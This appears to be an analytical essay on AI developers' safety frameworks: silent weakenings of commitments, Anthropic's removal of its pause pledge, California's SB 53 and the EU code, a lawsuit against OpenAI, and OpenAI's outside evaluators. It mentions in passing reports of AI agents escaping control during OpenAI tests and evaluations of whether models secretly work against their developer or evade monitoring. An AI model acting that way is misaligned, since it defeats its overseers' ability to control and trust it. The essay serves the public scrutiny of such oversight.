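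By the strict measure, developers failed to identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. By the lenient measure, they missed 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers mentioned the subject of a changed commitment about as often whether it had become weaker or stronger, but they were less likely to make the direction of the change clear when it had become weaker. Google DeepMind, for instance, had given a doubling of the pace of AI progress as an example of a dangerous acceleration. It removed the number and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

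Zhu's significance test puts the probability that chance alone would produce the strict difference at about 2%. That figure overstates the evidence, because the test treats every change as independent, while the same people usually write all the changes in a revision. The difference ran in the same direction in seven of the eight pairs, but some pairs contained only two or four strengthenings. This is moderate evidence for decoupling, but it doesn't show that anyone meant to hide anything, since the people who write a changelog may just be proudest of what they added.

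The study's main weakness is that one person designed it, wrote the coding rules and made the final decisions. A Claude model did the first round of coding, and no other human coded any of it independently. Repeated runs mostly agreed, but that shows only that the model applied the rules consistently.

Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu on whether a change was announced was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The two models' coding would have lowered the strict rate in the sample from 58% to between 52% and 55%.

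The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict one. It fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Another possible source of bias is that Claude models judged documents written by Anthropic, which makes them, although 67% of traced changes are still weakenings if Anthropic is left out. Nobody has calculated the same rate for banks or drug companies, so it isn't clear whether 64% is unusually high.

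### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

Many people noticed in February 2026 that Anthropic had removed its commitment to pause, but fewer had noticed when the company first weakened it in October 2024. The original 2023 policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. Version 2.0 instead required it to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" and allowed temporary measures. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account, and the policy's changelog describes the company as keeping its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

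Anthropic kept part of the commitment, still promising to pause the training of certain models until it had the ASL-3 security measures in place. But Williams and Freund trace an exception through the footnotes. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

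Version 3.0 replaced the pause commitment with three promises that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its models? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its highly capable model | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk | Yes, until it has done so |
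| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

One careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the second promise. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to begin with strict safeguards that it could relax if competitors didn't have them, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and adds to them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. The two approaches might lead to similar decisions if Anthropic had perfect information about competitors. But when it is unsure, the new policy lets it go ahead.

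Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also says it would lose the ability to do useful safety research, and Williams and Freund accept that this second problem is real. But they think a pause would be a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might push governments and other companies to act. They don't think a report that calls the risk unacceptable and then defends a release would have the same effect. They also argue that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

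The disagreement is largely about how other companies would respond. Suppose Anthropic's models add 1 unit of risk and each of four competitors adds 2, but Anthropic's research reduces each competitor's risk to 1.5. The total is 7 units if Anthropic continues and 8 if it pauses and its research stops. If its pause persuades one competitor to pause too, the total falls to 6. The argument against pausing alone therefore depends on fairly confident assumptions about how much the research reduces risk and how little other companies would react. Anthropic's decision in November to postpone a stage of training is a small test of those reactions, though a two-month delay is a far smaller sacrifice than an indefinite pause.

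The focus on the pause also drew attention away from smaller changes. The rewrite removed a promise to keep a list of other capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved promises about security audits to a separate compliance document. Zhu found that Anthropic's announcement identified neither change.

### Grades and voluntary pledges

Public grades could discourage companies from weakening their frameworks, but they usually measure where a company stands at one moment. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade a few months after the company dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic led in five of the six areas, and OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received failing grades.

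These results are compatible with Zhu's, because Anthropic could weaken several commitments and still have a stronger framework than its competitors. A company's rank is even less informative about change. Meta rose from sixth to fourth while xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so Meta would have gained one of its two places even if its practices had stayed the same. To detect a weakened commitment, graders would have to score the old and new versions of each company's framework against the same criteria.

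In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether companies had kept promises that they couldn't revise so easily. In 2023 the White House began collecting eight commitments from AI companies, on subjects such as testing, security and research into social risks. The researchers divided these into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for public evidence from 16 companies up to the end of 2024.

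The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only in July 2024. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero meant that the researchers had found no adequate evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would still have scored zero. The score therefore measures disclosure more than compliance. Some of the 11 also had little need for the commitment, because they mostly used other companies' models. The White House hadn't set up any way to monitor the companies, and only one of the eight commitments required them to report publicly.

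The method could also produce scores that were too generous. Wang and colleagues accepted only evidence that the companies had published themselves, not leaks or news reports. OpenAI got the top score for a period in which it closed its Superalignment team, after reportedly giving it far less computing power than promised. One question was whether a company advanced AI safety research, and OpenAI could answer yes by publishing some, whatever share of its resources the work received.

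The study also has no measurements from before the commitments. A company that already tested its models in 2022 got the same credit as one that started because of its promise, so the scores can't show how much the promises changed what companies did.

### Laws about a company's own framework

California and the European Union have since given these documents some legal force. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

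According to the law firm O'Melveny, developers must also publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, and large developers must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services their assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These assessments could expose problems that a product launch would not, although the public may not see the assessments. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

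The EU's code of practice requires companies that sign it to assess their frameworks at least once a year. For every update, they must write a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

| | Who writes the framework | What the company must do after a change | Who checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Anthropic | Publish the new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences | Anthropic, with an outside review of procedures about once a year |
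| SB 53 | The developer | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | California's attorney general |
| EU code | The developer | Give the AI Office the update and a changelog within five business days | The AI Office |

In all three cases, the company still decides how strict its framework will be. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said in Fortune (2026) that SB 53 requires little, because a company can adopt whatever safety plan it likes and change it as needed, provided it doesn't break the plan or lie about it. This can discourage strict promises, because a company could be fined for releasing a dangerous model it had promised to hold back, but probably not if it had promised only to "consider" holding it back.

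The deadlines also let developers change a requirement just before a release. Under the 30-day rule, a developer could weaken a requirement on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the new requirement three weeks later. Anthropic's own rule is stricter on this point.

Zhu argues that neither law requires the most useful information, because a developer can justify a revision in general terms without listing the commitments it weakened. The strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to conclude that the law made things worse, but there is no sign yet that it made revisions clearer. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment. The AI Office already receives the updates and could calculate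 the rate itself.

Legal duties can also apply to a document that few people read, such as Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Its changelog describes four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check whether the changelog is complete.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex led to the first prominent claim that a developer had broken SB 53, which OpenAI denied. When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, it used older, more general laws. The state accuses the company of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The suit followed the Hugging Face break-in, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first by a state over such attacks.

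California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without enough monitoring and misled the public about its safety. He blames a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint also mentions more than 80 reports in which OpenAI told the state it had lost control of AI agents during tests. These are the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

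Under general laws, the state doesn't have to settle what "large-scale internal deployment" means in OpenAI's framework if it can show that the testing was unfair to the public or that OpenAI described it misleadingly. A vague framework would therefore be less useful as a defence.

The fines may be small. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would pay $400,000 in total, though the court could count violations differently. A court order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would matter more. The case may also make internal records public, which would give outsiders evidence that OpenAI hadn't selected.

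### A deadline for a specific task

A law can leave less room for interpretation if it specifies the task and the deadline. In November 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the software flaws on its public list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The original order normally allowed two weeks for recently identified flaws and six months for older ones. Private firms could read the same list but didn't have to obey the order, so the agencies can be compared with them.

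Suppose, for example, that the typical repair time fell from 60 days to 20 at federal agencies and from 60 to 45 at private firms. The firms' improvement suggests that publishing the list cut repair times by about 15 days, and the legal duty would account for roughly the other 25 days of the agencies' 40-day reduction. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

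The analyst must also count flaws that nobody repaired. If only completed repairs are counted, an agency that fixes one flaw in two days and ignores nine others has an average repair time of two days. The share of flaws repaired by the deadline is a better measure, and corresponds to the compliance rate for AI releases.

SB 53 doesn't allow such a clear test, because it covers the large American developers at about the same time and each one writes its own requirements. Researchers could learn more if the law required every developer to do a few identical tasks, such as investigating a serious alert within a fixed number of hours.

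### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators could in principle see what laws and published documents leave out. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" to OpenAI. On November 16, the day California sued, the company announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI said in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* that the agreements also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

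| Evaluator | What it will examine | Access | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which employees they can freely speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, with records of its behaviour and monitoring | Covers one training run, less than METR had proposed |
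| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with selected models, test results and safety documents | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | "Deep access", without much detail | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers |

This is far more than outsiders had before. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was sometimes wrong or overconfident. (Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

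Still, the evaluators have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read Slack, the company's internal messaging system. She also says that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, which may discourage employees from reporting a manager.

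OpenAI replied that there are no established standards for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but the company being examined still has a lot of control over who they speak to. Some restrictions are reasonable, since a leak of model weights or security details could do serious harm.

Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it couldn't answer, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if that information supports a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

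The rule about conversations is stricter. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that a manager dismissed a serious warning so that training could continue. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its findings, but readers might never learn what the employee said.

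Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired think the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide problems. They may hold a grudge, but they had worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI reportedly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, current employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

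Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four assessments is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The evaluators could still happen to find cases where it departed from a threshold rule. METR, for example, will see monitoring records for one training run and might be able to compare when an alert was raised with when staff responded. An outsider could have found the late response in September this way, without relying on OpenAI to report it.

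Departures from a ranking of safety projects would be much harder to detect. An evaluator would need the same dated ranking and staffing records as an auditor, and none of the four announced assessments covers them. If an executive moved half the engineers from one safety project to another, an evaluator studying a single training run would probably not notice.

Release decisions may become easier to examine. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results influence release decisions. If Transluce can see the cases where OpenAI released a model despite a bad result and those where it held back, it could start to count overrides in both directions.
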